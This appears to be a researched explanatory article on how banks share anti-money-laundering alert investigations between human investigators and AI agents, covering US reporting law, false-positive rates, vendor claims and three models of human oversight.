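# How people and AI share financial-crime investigations: review triggers, escalation, overrides and feedback

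## How an alert becomes a decision

Banks and payment firms investigate financial crime to establish whether a customer's activity points to money laundering, fraud or a breach of sanctions, and whether to report it to the authorities. An investigation usually begins when a monitoring or screening system raises an alert, which a person or software must then resolve. Most alerts turn out to concern ordinary behaviour, but firms employ teams of investigators to check them individually. Software built on machine learning and language models now ranks alerts, collects evidence and drafts reports, and some products can close an alert with no person involved. Practitioners disagree about how much of the work to automate. Much of the disagreement is about procedure: which alerts a person must see, what evidence that person gets, what happens when the person and the model differ, and how a firm discovers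 its mistakes.

Banks fit the software into a sequence of steps that predates it. The American version is a good example because supervisors publish the manual their examiners use.

### From alert to report

Murphy, Robu and Steinert (2020), in *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime*, an article for the consultancy McKinsey, describe an imaginary New York schoolteacher who sends three international wires in about six weeks, of $9,900, $9,800 and $7,800, to an entity in Bangkok. Her bank expected fewer than three such wires a year, worth less than $10,000 in all. A monitoring system can catch this with a rule that compares the wires with her expected activity, or with a statistical comparison between her and similar customers. Referrals from staff and inquiries from law enforcement enter the same process, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*,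 a chapter of the examiners' manual on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US anti-money-laundering law. (FFIEC is the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US bank supervisors coordinate.)

An investigator then does a first review, often called Level 1. If the file holds an obvious explanation, such as a property purchase abroad, the investigator closes the alert. Otherwise the investigator escalates it to Level 2, where it becomes a case and gets a fuller investigation. The Level 2 investigator reviews the account history, the bank's information about the customer and public sources, then writes down a conclusion and recommends whether to file a report. The recommendation typically goes to a person or committee that makes the final decision. In a small bank one employee may do several of these jobs, while a large bank may give each to its own department.

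The decision-maker must apply the legal standard in the federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. It requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction involves or adds up to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of three things. The first is that the money comes from crime or the transaction serves to disguise that it does. The second is that the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

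The teacher's wires would fit best under the last ground. The $10,000 reporting threshold applies to cash, although the wires, at just under that amount, look like an attempt to stay below it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives these reports, has told banks that even cash transactions near the threshold do not by themselves require a SAR (FinCEN, 2025). The bank does not have to prove a crime, which is the job of law enforcement. FFIEC calls the choice to file an "inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank's process is sound.

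The Treasury was considering raising the threshold amounts in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The rule on compliance programmes that FinCEN proposed in April would not change SAR requirements, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

A bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of its "initial detection" of facts that may justify one. According to FFIEC, an alert from a monitoring system is not initial detection, and the 30 days begin only once an appropriate review has led the bank to find the activity suspicious. The bank must finish that review within a reasonable time, which depends on the circumstances. If it had no suspect on the date of initial detection, it may take another 30 days to file, up to a maximum of 60. For urgent matters, such as laundering in progress, it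 must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

An AI agent might assemble the facts and reach a reasoned finding of suspicion within minutes of the alert, days before a person opens the file. Under FFIEC guidance, the filing period starts when the bank "knows or has reason to suspect", so a cautious bank would log the time of the agent's finding and treat that day as a possible start of the period.

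If the teacher's wires continue after the first report, the bank can follow an optional FinCEN timetable. Under it, the first report is due by day 30, a 90-day period then ends on day 120, and a second report is due by day 150. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified that banks need not follow this timetable or conduct a separate review of the customer after each SAR.

The bank must keep each report and its supporting documents for five years and must not reveal to the customer that a report exists. In the 2025 answers, FinCEN and the regulators state that banks are not required to document decisions not to file, and that a short statement will usually suffice if a bank chooses to write one. The examiners' manual still includes advice to document these decisions, but a notice at the top refers examiners to the 2025 answers. A firm that lets AI close alerts has reason to keep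 more than a short statement, because the cases the model missed are among the closed alerts, and nobody can later work out why it closed them without a record of the evidence it had.

### Why most alerts are false positives

A false positive is an alert on activity that turns out to be legitimate. Honest customers trigger monitoring rules because a house sale, an inheritance or a large gift can look as abnormal on an account as laundered money. They also vastly outnumber launderers, so a rule that wrongly flags even a small share of them produces many false positives. A bank can narrow its rules, but then it misses more crime. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day and so overlooks people who deposit slightly less. In its examination procedures, FFIEC also warns against tailoring alert volumes solely to existing staffing. Datos Insights'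 *Are You Too Negative About False Positives?* describes false positives as a necessary by-product of automated monitoring, because the alternative is to review millions of transactions by hand.

Closing a false positive takes time because the investigator has to find the innocent explanation, and the facts needed to establish it are spread across different systems. In a discussion paper on anti-money-laundering work, the consultancy EY points to scattered data sources with no central summary and the work of reading and summarising documents. Murphy and colleagues describe investigators who switch between applications and enter data by hand to create a formal paper trail, even for false positives. The software vendor SymphonyAI estimates that a whole case takes about three hours, including 17 minutes of transaction analysis at Level 2, up to 25 minutes of drafting and nearly an hour of final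 quality control. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Madhu Nadig of Flagright, another vendor, says investigating an average alert takes about five minutes. These figures could both be right, since most alerts never become cases, but they come from companies that sell products meant to reduce this work.

The industry's often-repeated percentages rest on weak evidence. When the financial-technology company FIS began selling an investigation agent in October 2026, it said that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives and that assembling data takes 40 to 60% of investigation time. The Paypers (2026) repeated both figures. FIS (2026) credits the first to Datos Insights (2023) and the second to AnChain.AI (2025), which sells investigation software. If the first figure comes from Datos Insights' 2023 survey of anti-money-laundering professionals, it is a practitioners'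 estimate rather than a count of outcomes. McKinsey's figures have even less support. Murphy and colleagues say in a footnote, without citing a source, that false positives exceed 90% at most banks, and they introduce the claim that up to 85% of compliance work is administrative with the words "When asked, banks say".

The figures also measure different things. According to the same footnote, 80 to 90% of the alerts that become SARs lead to no action. If 10% of alerts become SARs and 10 to 20% of those lead to action, one or two alerts in a hundred lead to action, which matches the figure in the article's main text. A bank that counts only alerts without a SAR as false positives will report a lower rate than a bank that also counts unused SARs. A paper on the website of Swift, the interbank messaging network, gives false-positive rates of about 70 to 95% but says only 2 to 10% of alerts end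 in a report. If the false-positive rate is near 70%, many alerts are neither false positives nor reported. The paper describes such data as "difficult to collate". It is safe to say that a large majority of monitoring alerts lead to no report or action, but any exact percentage is a guess.

Vendors' projected time savings can be checked against the share of time investigators spend gathering data. FIS projects that its agent, which Amalgamated Bank helped design, will cut the bank's case investigation time by about 98%. The projection is based on the bank's analysis of its workflows, and there are no measured results yet. If assembling data takes 40 to 60% of an investigator's time, eliminating that task would cut investigation time by only 40 to 60%. A 98% cut is possible only if data assembly takes up nearly all the investigation time at this bank, or if the agent also takes over most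 of the analysis.

### McKinsey's investigator-centered proposal

Murphy and colleagues thought that better-tuned alerts would not end this waste. They argued that banks had built their programmes to satisfy regulators, and that catching criminals had become secondary. They cited estimates that the authorities intercept less than 1% of illicit flows, and argued that relatively few of the investigations that lead to enforcement start with automated alerts. Most start with a law-enforcement inquiry or adverse news about a customer. They wanted banks to begin from such leads, form teams that include former police officers and data scientists, give those teams better tools, build partnerships with outside agencies, and drop any work that the law did not require and the police did not need.

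Murphy and colleagues support their proposal by comparing success rates. In the United States, 95% of investigations that answer FinCEN's information requests yield positive results, and one bank's intelligence unit reported more than 80%, against under 2% for ordinary alerts. This comparison makes the proposal look better than it should, because a FinCEN request concerns someone whom an investigator already had grounds to suspect, whereas monitoring exists partly to find people whom nobody suspects yet. Murphy and colleagues anticipate the objections that investigation is the job of the police and that banks which do more of it will face higher costs and expectations. They reply that few banks would call the existing division of labour effective.

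Their complaint about tools has held up better. They write that technology budgets had gone into data and detection models, while investigators had received little beyond workflow software that served as "task trackers and systems of record". They propose a dashboard instead and use the schoolteacher's case to illustrate it. A single screen shows her job and balances, the three wires, the activity her bank expected, her earlier alerts and a chart of transactions by value and risk. It also lists questions to pursue: where the money came from, what the transfers were for and who the recipient is.

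The article covers what investigators should work on and with which tools, but it barely addresses how a decision should pass between a model and a person. For instance, Murphy and colleagues list "auto-adjudication" of potential false positives as a useful feature of news-screening software but don't settle whether a person must confirm the result. This omission matters more now that software can carry out an investigation as well as display it.

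### Scores, assistants and agents

A risk-scoring model takes data about an alert, such as the amount, the destination and the customer's history, and returns a score that banks use to rank the queue. The model doesn't gather evidence or write an explanation on its own. A language-model assistant works on text at an investigator's request, for example by summarising documents or drafting the narrative of a suspicious activity report (SAR). The investigator decides what to look up next.

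An AI agent is a system built on a language model that gathers evidence with tools over several steps, then proposes or decides the alert's disposition (its recorded outcome). The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* describes a product in which several agents assess the customer's behaviour, analyse transactions, validate the customer's profile and review earlier alerts. The system then recommends a next step. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports that McKinsey, in October 2026, distinguished tools that help an analyst with single tasks from agents that coordinate a whole investigation.

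Scoring models, assistants and agents introduce errors at different points. A bad score puts an alert in the wrong part of the queue. An assistant may misstate a document, but the investigator chose that document and can open it to check. An agent also chooses which records to fetch, so its summary may be accurate but omit a record that would have changed the outcome.

The authority a bank gives its software need not match how capable the software is. A bank can let a crude score close every alert below a cut-off, or limit a sophisticated agent to recommendations. Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025) describes an agent that can either recommend an outcome or close the alert, depending on how the customer configures it.

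That setting determines when a person checks the work. With FIS's agent, a case stays open until an analyst confirms the closure. Alternatively, the software can close alerts itself and people can re-examine a sample afterwards. Checking before closure can prevent a wrong decision, but it takes a person's time on every alert and achieves nothing if the person confirms without looking. Sampling takes much less time and can show how often the software errs, but it leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected and finds the others only after days or weeks. A bank can still file a late SAR on a wrongly closed laundering alert, but it may be unable to recover a payment that sanctions screening should have stopped. Firms can describe either arrangement as human oversight, so the phrase means little unless they specify which one they use.

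### An invented bank

At a hypothetical bank, monitoring systems raise 10,000 alerts a month. A competent decision-maker with all the facts would file a report on 200 of them. An AI agent examines every alert, proposes closing 7,000 and sends the other 3,000 to people.

| Invented bank, one month | Alerts | Deserve a report | Share that deserve a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes closing | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% |
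| AI sends to people | 3,000 | 186 | 6.2% |
| All alerts | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

A real bank would have to estimate the middle column of counts, which accounts for much of the difficulty in designing these systems. Here 98% of alerts are false positives, but the monitoring is not necessarily careless. If the bank has a million customers and each of the 9,800 false alerts concerns a different one, monitoring has wrongly flagged just under 1% of customers that month.

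If the bank accepts every proposed closure, the miss rate (the share of AI-closed alerts that should have been escalated) is 14 in 7,000, or 0.2%. Those 14 are also 7% of the 200 alerts that deserved a report. Both percentages are correct, but the first makes the system look better. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either, because a program that closed all 10,000 alerts would be right 98% of the time and would never produce a report.

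If people at the bank check all 7,000 proposed closures at Nadig's five minutes an alert, the work takes about 583 hours a month. That is about 42 hours for each of the 14 mistakes, even if the reviewers catch them all. Nadig's figure is one minute an alert when an agent has already prepared the investigation. At that rate, review takes about eight hours per mistake, but only if a reviewer can spot the error in a minute.

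## Three views on what AI may decide

Investigators at the invented bank could confirm each of the 7,000 closures that its agent proposes each month. The bank could instead let the agent close those alerts and have investigators re-examine a sample. It could also let the agent decide most of the other 3,000 alerts, so that people see only those the agent cannot resolve.

Practitioners defend three arrangements. Under assisted review, AI prepares the evidence and a person decides every alert. Under tiered automation, AI may close low-risk alerts that meet conditions the bank set in advance, while people decide the rest and check samples of the closed alerts. Under agent-led decision, AI investigates and decides by default, while people supervise it and handle the exceptions.

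Assisted review has the most support so far. *Navigating the shift*, a Moody's survey of 600 risk and compliance professionals, found that 47% of organisations want AI to recommend and a person to decide. Another 27% allow some autonomy, subject to audits and monitoring, and 4.5% trust AI to act fully on its own. The survey covers risk and compliance work in general. Only 26% of respondents were using agentic AI, so many of the answers probably reflect policy or expectation more than experience.

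Most of the public evidence comes from companies with an interest in the results. Vendors earn more when banks automate more, consultants sell advice on the change, and a bank that has just launched an agent wants it to look successful. Chartis Research warns in *The Agentic Maturity Spectrum in Financial Crime*, a report distributed by the vendor Unit21, that vendors' claims have outpaced the market's ability to evaluate them and that some products sold as agentic are not. Long records of live use are also scarce. In a Chartis survey, over 20% of banks had AI fully operational in anti-money-laundering transaction monitoring, but most of what banks use is older machine learning and text processing.

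### Assisted review

The case for assisted review starts from accountability. A head of compliance told Moody's that "you can't outsource accountability" and concluded that human involvement has to be mandatory. If a bank closes an alert on a customer who turns out to be a launderer, its supervisor will question the bank and its officers, and they will need someone who can explain the decision. KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* describes executives eager for agentic AI and compliance teams "pumping the brakes". This split is consistent with the accountability argument, since compliance teams have to answer for the mistakes.

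That argument is not enough on its own, though. The head of a compliance department already answers for thousands of closures by junior investigators without seeing them, relying on training, procedures and quality checks. A bank could treat an AI agent the same way. Defenders of assisted review must therefore also argue that a person adds something to the individual decision. Brian Borawski of M&T Bank did so on a conference panel in 2026. Ferro (2026), who moderated the panel and works for SymphonyAI, reports in *Direct from ACAMS* that Borawski said AI can assemble the work behind a decision, but a person applies the bank's appetite for risk and brings the nuance. For instance, an investigator might know that a branch has already asked the customer about a transfer, even if nobody entered the answer in a database.

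The investigation agent that FIS built with the AI company Anthropic follows this view, because an analyst must confirm every closure. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models in FIS's private cloud. The agent compares each alert with the customer's type, history and expected behaviour, assembles the evidence, and gives the analyst a recommendation with reasons. FIS designed it to distinguish, for example, a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits deliberately kept below the reporting threshold. According to The Paypers, each statement links to the record, document or cheque image behind it. The software logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision, so an auditor can see where the analyst and the agent differed.

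FIS argues that investigators have enough judgement but too little time to use it. Stan Szwalbenest, its head of enterprise fraud and financial crimes, blames slow investigations on scattered evidence and on treating all alerts the same way. If he is right, a bank can get most of the benefit by automating evidence gathering and leaving the decisions to investigators.

Amalgamated Bank was still deploying the agent in October 2026. Besides the 98% cut in case investigation time, it projects cuts of more than 90% in Level 1 review time and more than 80% in the time to prepare a SAR narrative. FIS (2026) was less precise in May, when BMO and Amalgamated were both helping to develop the agent. It announced that the agent would shorten investigations "from hours to minutes" in one sentence and "from days to minutes" in another.

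The Level 1 projection is hard to reconcile with the reasons for having a person decide. If an average alert takes five minutes, as Nadig of Flagright estimates, a 90% cut leaves 30 seconds to read the agent's summary, open the linked records and think about what might be missing. Amalgamated's alerts may take longer than five minutes. But the less time an analyst spends confirming, the less they can add to the agent's conclusion, and an analyst who confirms in seconds may be accountable for a decision they didn't really make.

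Commerzbank, a large German bank, also says that its people decide. Hans-Georg Beyer, the bank's former group chief compliance officer, says in McKinsey's October 2026 report on transaction monitoring that "all judgments remain with our team", according to The Tribune. The bank makes a weaker commitment on a page about its use of AI, which quotes Christiane Vorspel as saying, "We determine the scope of application and the degree of autonomy of our AI" (Commerzbank, 2026). A bank whose AI agent closed half its alerts could truthfully say the same, because it would have chosen that degree of autonomy. Vorspel's example is about software development.

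Commerzbank also uses AI a step earlier, to detect suspicious activity. Hawk says in *Commerzbank optimizes anti money laundering measures through AI partnership* that its software has made the bank's alerts more accurate and reduced false positives. A detection model reduces false positives by leaving some transactions unflagged, and no investigator reviews those as alerts. Beyer's "all judgments" can therefore cover only the activity that reaches his former team. Every large bank has to limit what people review, since it could not employ enough of them to read each payment. Under assisted review, people judge only the activity that raises an alert. A reasonable defence of that choice is that an alert puts the bank on notice that a particular customer has done something the bank had decided to look for.

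### Tiered automation

Borawski wanted people firmly in the loop wherever a decision carries regulatory accountability or materially affects a customer. His examples were filing SARs, making complex sanctions decisions, onboarding higher-risk prospects, restricting accounts and ending customer relationships. Closing an alert on an honest customer sends no report to the authorities and does not affect the customer. Advocates of tiered automation think such closures are rarely worth a person's time.

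They argue that attention is scarce and should go to the risky alerts. In his interview with PYMNTS, Nadig describes a team that can investigate roughly 1,000 alerts a week at a firm whose systems raise several thousand. The rest pile up, with suspicious alerts among the harmless ones. If an agent closes the alerts that have obvious explanations, the team can spend its time on the others.

Automatic closure might also let a bank look for more crime, because it could raise more alerts if the harmless ones took little effort to resolve. Help Net Security reports a claim by Sigma360, a screening vendor, that compliance departments have missed real risks because they avoided large-scale screening of news reports, knowing they could not handle the alerts. The volume of alerts also leads banks to set monitoring thresholds too high.

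Nadig's figures, however, weaken the argument about queues. If each alert prepared by an agent takes one minute to review, as he estimates, the team that handles 1,000 alerts a week could handle about 5,000, with a person deciding every one. That may be enough to keep up with "several thousand". Tiered automation would then be necessary only if volumes were higher still or if one-minute reviews were too hasty to be useful. But Nadig says that autonomous agents could clear a backlog of 100,000 low-risk alerts in minutes, while the assisted team would need 20 weeks even if no new alerts arrived.

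Verafin says in *From Automation to Intelligence* (2026) that most organisations begin by keeping the final decision for themselves, and that many later find automatic decisions in lower-risk scenarios "no different than tuning a traditional monitoring system". Verafin sells financial-crime software, but the comparison has some merit. When a bank raises an alert threshold from $5,000 to $6,000, the transactions in between stop producing alerts and nobody examines them individually. An AI agent that investigates an alert before closing it gives the customer more scrutiny than raising the threshold would.

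The comparison also fails because a bank can state a threshold in one sentence, and the threshold treats the same transaction the same way every time, which an agent may not do. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* describes evaluations that McKinsey reported in October 2026, in which consistency across repeated runs on the same input ranged from 72% to 100%. One bank that ran ten evaluations of its customer onboarding set minimum standards of 80% accuracy and 70% consistency. Those standards might be tolerable for a draft that a person will check, but they would be hard to defend for closures that nobody checks. High consistency alone would not be enough either, since an agent that closed every alert would be perfectly consistent.

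Raising the alert threshold leaves no file on customers who fall below it, but when an AI agent closes an alert, it creates a file showing that the bank noticed the customer, examined the activity and took no further action. That file protects the bank if the reasoning was sound and can count against it if not.

Flagright and Sigma360 both sell agents that can close alerts. A Flagright customer uploads its standard operating procedures, which tell analysts what to check and when to close or escalate, and the software configures an agent from them. The customer can then run the agent on past alerts and compare the results with its analysts' decisions. Sardine's *The Agentic Oversight Framework* also recommends using operating procedures as training material and as a baseline for such back-tests. A back-test can reveal gross errors before they do harm. But high agreement with analysts, like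 overall accuracy, means little when nearly all alerts end in closure. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert, the back-test scores the agent as correct for closing it too.

Sigma360's agent has a narrower job. It reviews screening matches, usually to assess whether a name in a risk database or news report refers to the bank's customer. When the agent only recommends, analysts see a match score, a risk score and an explanation, and can accept, reject or modify the result. A dashboard tracks their overrides. A bank could run the agent this way for some months, study the overrides and then switch on automatic closure for the kinds of match it had handled reliably.

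CafeF's *McKinsey* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese news site, reports that McKinsey lists three tasks at which AI is weaker: confirming that adverse news concerns the right person, judging whether behaviour is reasonable, and judging whether information about a customer's wealth is consistent. AI did better where data could easily verify the answer. Even within name matching, some alerts may be easy to settle, for example when the birth dates differ, so a low-risk tier should depend on the evidence in each file as well as the type of alert. Sardine argues that language models are especially strong in complex edge cases, but it compares them with rules and older machine learning, so it does not show that agents should take hard cases away from people.

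Sigma360 claims its agent reduces manual match reviews by up to 90%. Neither its launch announcement nor Nadig's interview gives a miss rate. Without one, a bank cannot tell whether such a reduction is safe, because an agent could save the same amount of time by closing alerts carelessly. To show that its tiers work, a bank would have to publish the conditions for automatic closure, the number of alerts closed under them and the number of those closures that later checks found to be wrong.

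Tiered automation changes investigators' jobs as well as their caseload. Kunal Bisariya of TD Bank Group, who sat on the same panel as Borawski, expected a whole layer of operational staff to move into AI governance. They would validate samples of the model's output, watch for changes in its behaviour and do below-the-line testing, which examines activity just under the alert threshold. Bisariya maintained that AI does not make decisions and called it a filter that can search thousands of transactions and surface those that need a second look. But if nobody reviews what the filter leaves out, it has in practice decided those cases. Ferro treats the two panellists' positions as complementary. Together they come close to tiered automation, in which people make the consequential decisions and check samples of the rest.

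### Agent-led decision

In October 2026 Starling Bank, a British digital bank, was using an agent that investigates transaction-monitoring alerts and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers (2026) reports that the agent does this and produces the audit trail in a single pass. Starling built the agent into its core banking system, so it can read current account data and past behaviour without waiting for other systems. At 17 seconds an alert, one agent would process the invented bank's 10,000 alerts in about 47 hours, compared with about 833 hours of work for people who took five minutes an alert.

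Bernadette Smith, Starling's chief customer and banking officer, expects compliance to depend on agents of this kind rather than on larger teams of analysts or faster rule engines. When an agent decides an alert at once, the alert cannot sit in a backlog while the money moves on. McKinsey says in *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* that tools which support human investigators raise productivity by only 15 to 20%, and that larger gains require agents that do the work from start to finish, with people needed only for exceptions, oversight and coaching.

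It is unclear how closely Starling's deployment fits this model. According to The Paypers, the bank has not disclosed how far people review the agent's decisions. It also has not released alert volumes, false-positive rates or earlier investigation times. If investigators confirm every closure and approve every report to Britain's National Crime Agency, the arrangement is closer to assisted review. The 17-second figure does not show that the agent is accurate, because an agent can reach a wrong decision just as quickly.

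Starling's recent history is a reason to want more detail. In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £28,959,426 for failings in its sanctions screening and for repeatedly breaching a requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers. Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its controls had not kept pace. Until early 2023 it screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list, and it had no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening. Faster investigation would not have solved that problem, because investigators cannot work on alerts that the screening never raised. Rapid growth explains why a bank would want capacity that does not depend on hiring, but a bank with that record also has to show how it tests the agent.

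McKinsey says in an article that, from experience, one person can typically supervise 20 or more AI agents, with a productivity gain of 200 to 2,000%. A chart in the version printed in its risk journal, McKinsey (2025), shows 15 to 20 agents per person and presents a 20-fold increase as "raw productivity potential".

The 20-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the article's advice on exceptions. McKinsey suggests that people handle only the most complex cases, typically less than 15 to 20% of the total. If they handle 15%, and those cases take no longer than average, human work falls to 15% of its former level. That is a gain of less than sevenfold, not counting time spent on supervision. A 20-fold gain requires exceptions to take no more than 5% of the original work, although the most complex cases usually take the longest.

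McKinsey's main example is a global bank that used AI agents to check new customers. The bank organised them into ten squads of four or five, and each squad had its own quality-assurance agent. One squad extracted information from company filings and websites, another consulted the government register, and others traced the owners and screened them for sanctions and political connections. The last squad compiled a file with a recommendation, which a human supervisor still had to review. Registers and filings hold many of the answers needed for this kind of customer due diligence, but an investigator who has to explain a suspicious payment often has no such source.

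Agent-led decision exposes the invented bank to more risk than tiered automation does. If people handled only 1,500 alerts, or 15% of the total, the agent would also decide 1,500 of the alerts it would otherwise send to people. Suspicious activity is 31 times as common among the alerts it would otherwise send to people as among those it proposes to close. The agent would presumably keep the less suspicious half, but the bank would be relying on it to identify that half correctly.

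### Measured results and projections

In its October 2026 report on transaction monitoring, McKinsey said it had seen banks cut human processing time in investigations by more than 40%. The Tribune's account does not give the number of banks or how they measured the reduction. McKinsey also found agents' reports more complete than analysts' reports against predefined checklists. This is useful, but a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. CafeF reported that productivity had roughly doubled, with equal or better quality, in McKinsey's own deployments, mostly at European banks in 2025 and 2026. These results were observed, but McKinsey has an interest in them because it helped to produce them.

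| Figure | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40% less human processing time in investigations | McKinsey, in The Tribune | Observed at some banks |
| Productivity about doubled | McKinsey, in CafeF | Observed in its own deployments |
| 17 seconds to a decision | Starling, in The Paypers | Reported for a deployed system, no accuracy figures |
| 30–50% less human effort in investigations | McKinsey, in The Tribune | Estimate of potential |
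| 30–70% less time on customer checks | McKinsey, in CafeF | Estimate |
| Over 90% less Level 1 time, about 98% less Level 2 time | Amalgamated Bank, in The Paypers | Projection |
| Up to 90% fewer manual match reviews | Sigma360, in Help Net Security | Vendor's claim |
| 20-fold productivity | McKinsey | Stated potential |

The observed gains are far smaller than the projected ones. A 40% cut in time allows the same staff to do about 1.7 times as much work. In McKinsey's 2025 chart, a practitioner who calls on agents for particular tasks could double their output, and one who supervises a whole factory of agents could increase it 20-fold. The 2026 report also stresses that people must assess the findings, fill gaps in the information and remain responsible for decisions. So far, McKinsey's results support assisted review better than agent-led decisions. They also weaken its earlier argument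 that tools which help people yield gains of only 15 to 20%.

Banks will still have a financial reason to reduce human checks. The Tribune reports that when McKinsey examined an agent on a customer-service task in banking, human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable cost and the language model's computing made up 20 to 25%. Reducing oversight could therefore save more than even free computing would. McKinsey includes checking samples instead of every output among the measures that could together cut costs by more than half. It cautions that in regulated work, how often to check is a matter of compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

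Other agents can do some of the checking, but McKinsey estimates that 30 to 50% of an agent network may have to be devoted to quality assurance and traceability. In its 2025 example, quality-assurance agents made up about 20 to 25% of each squad, though that count may leave out software for traceability. Agents built on the same model may also overlook the same evidence, so having many checkers does not guarantee an independent check.

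McKinsey has also concluded that a human in the loop is "no longer sufficient", because reliable oversight becomes harder as banks use more autonomous systems. Supporters of assisted review can take this as a reason to keep autonomy narrow. Supporters of agent-led decision can reply that a bank should test the whole system instead of relying on one tired reviewer per alert. Counting the people in the process cannot settle the disagreement, because the three arrangements use people for different things.

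### Where the views part

The law may rule out some arrangements regardless of their merits. If the law requires a person to decide each alert, only assisted review complies. If it requires a bank to run a sound process and report what it has reason to suspect, the other two arrangements may also comply. Which arrangements comply may differ between closing an alert and filing a report.

Assisted review depends on output that an investigator can check. Links to source records, like those in the FIS agent, let an analyst verify what the agent wrote but do not reveal records that the agent never fetched. If checking the output properly requires repeating the investigation, assisted review loses most of its time savings.

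Assisted review also depends on investigators catching errors when they have the means to do so. If they approve almost everything, assisted review is in effect agent-led decision, with only a delay and a signature added. If they catch most of the agent's mistakes, a bank that stops asking them to confirm decisions loses a real safeguard. How often investigators catch these mistakes has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from their seniority or sense of responsibility.

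Under tiered automation, the bank has to identify low-risk alerts without already knowing which ones are innocent, and a criterion that works for last year's customers may fail when criminals learn it. Agent-led decision has the same problem with exceptions, because the agent has to recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Banks that want to give an agent more authority will probably cite its override record, but few overrides may mean that the agent is good or that reviewers are inattentive. When a reviewer does disagree with the agent, either may be wrong.

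Once a bank lets an agent close alerts, it needs another way to find the ones closed by mistake. A random sample of 350 of the invented bank's 7,000 closures would contain none of the 14 mistakes about half the time. Supporters of automation have to show that checks of realistic size can find a problem before it does much damage.

The views also differ on learning. Supporters of more autonomy expect corrections to improve the agent over time. But a bank mostly learns whether an alert pointed to real crime when somebody investigates it, so an agent that closes more alerts alone may leave the bank with less evidence for correcting the agent.

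## What the law requires a person to decide

Anti-money-laundering law contains little about who must close an alert, and more about reports to the authorities and customers who lose their accounts. A bank therefore has to check the requirements separately for four acts: closing an alert, filing a SAR, restricting or ending a customer relationship, and changing the model. A country may require a person to decide one of these and leave another entirely to the bank.

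### The duty to report in the United States

The federal SAR rule places the duty to report on the bank and does not require any particular employee to form the suspicion. Under FinCEN's 2025 answers, a bank need not document a decision not to file, so federal rules do not require a record of who made that decision either.

Under a 2020 amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act, the duty to establish, maintain and enforce a compliance programme must "be performed by, persons in the United States" whom regulators can reach and supervise. FinCEN (2026), which summarises the amendment in the preamble to its April 2026 proposal on compliance programmes, treats the phrase as a matter of location and accountability. If the phrase barred software from performing any part of the duty, it would also rule out the monitoring systems that raise the alerts. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), each institution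 would have to name a compliance officer based in the United States, but staff abroad could still perform some of the work. The officer has to oversee day-to-day compliance, which does not require seeing every alert.

### Model guidance that leaves out agents

From 2011 to 2026, US supervisors judged banks' models against guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. A 2021 statement explained how that guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced both documents. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

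The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks develop, test, validate, monitor and govern models, including those they buy from vendors. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving".

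The guidance may cover only some of the systems that handle a single alert. Suppose a fixed rule at the invented bank flags a customer's wire transfers, a machine-learning model scores the alert, and an AI agent closes it. The guidance covers only the scoring model. The agent has the most influence on the outcome, but regulators have withdrawn the old text for it without issuing a replacement.

The guidance is advisory, even for the scoring model. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG notes that criticism can still follow if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. A bank whose model misses reportable activity can therefore get into trouble for the missed reports, but not for departing from the guidance.

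SR 26-2 does not tell banks to apply its principles to AI agents. A footnote applies them to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. For tools the guidance leaves out, the footnote says banks' own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls. *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, by the software vendor Cutover, quotes the statement about banks' own practices and concludes that the principles still apply to agents, which the footnote does not say. A bank may sensibly choose to use the principles for an agent, and many probably will.

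The regulators promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate FDIC request that touches on agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

### Credit for using AI

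FinCEN's April proposal would give banks a reason to adopt AI but would not specify how much they should let it decide. Before pursuing an enforcement action or a significant supervisory action against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank uses innovative tools such as AI "that demonstrate the effectiveness" of its programme. The director would also consider other factors, including whether the bank gives law enforcement highly useful information and focuses more on higher-risk customers than on lower-risk ones.

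The proposal ties the credit to demonstrated effectiveness, so a bank would need figures on what its agent missed as well as on the time it saved. Assisted review could earn the same credit as an agent that closes alerts alone, because the proposal mentions the tool but not how much authority it has.

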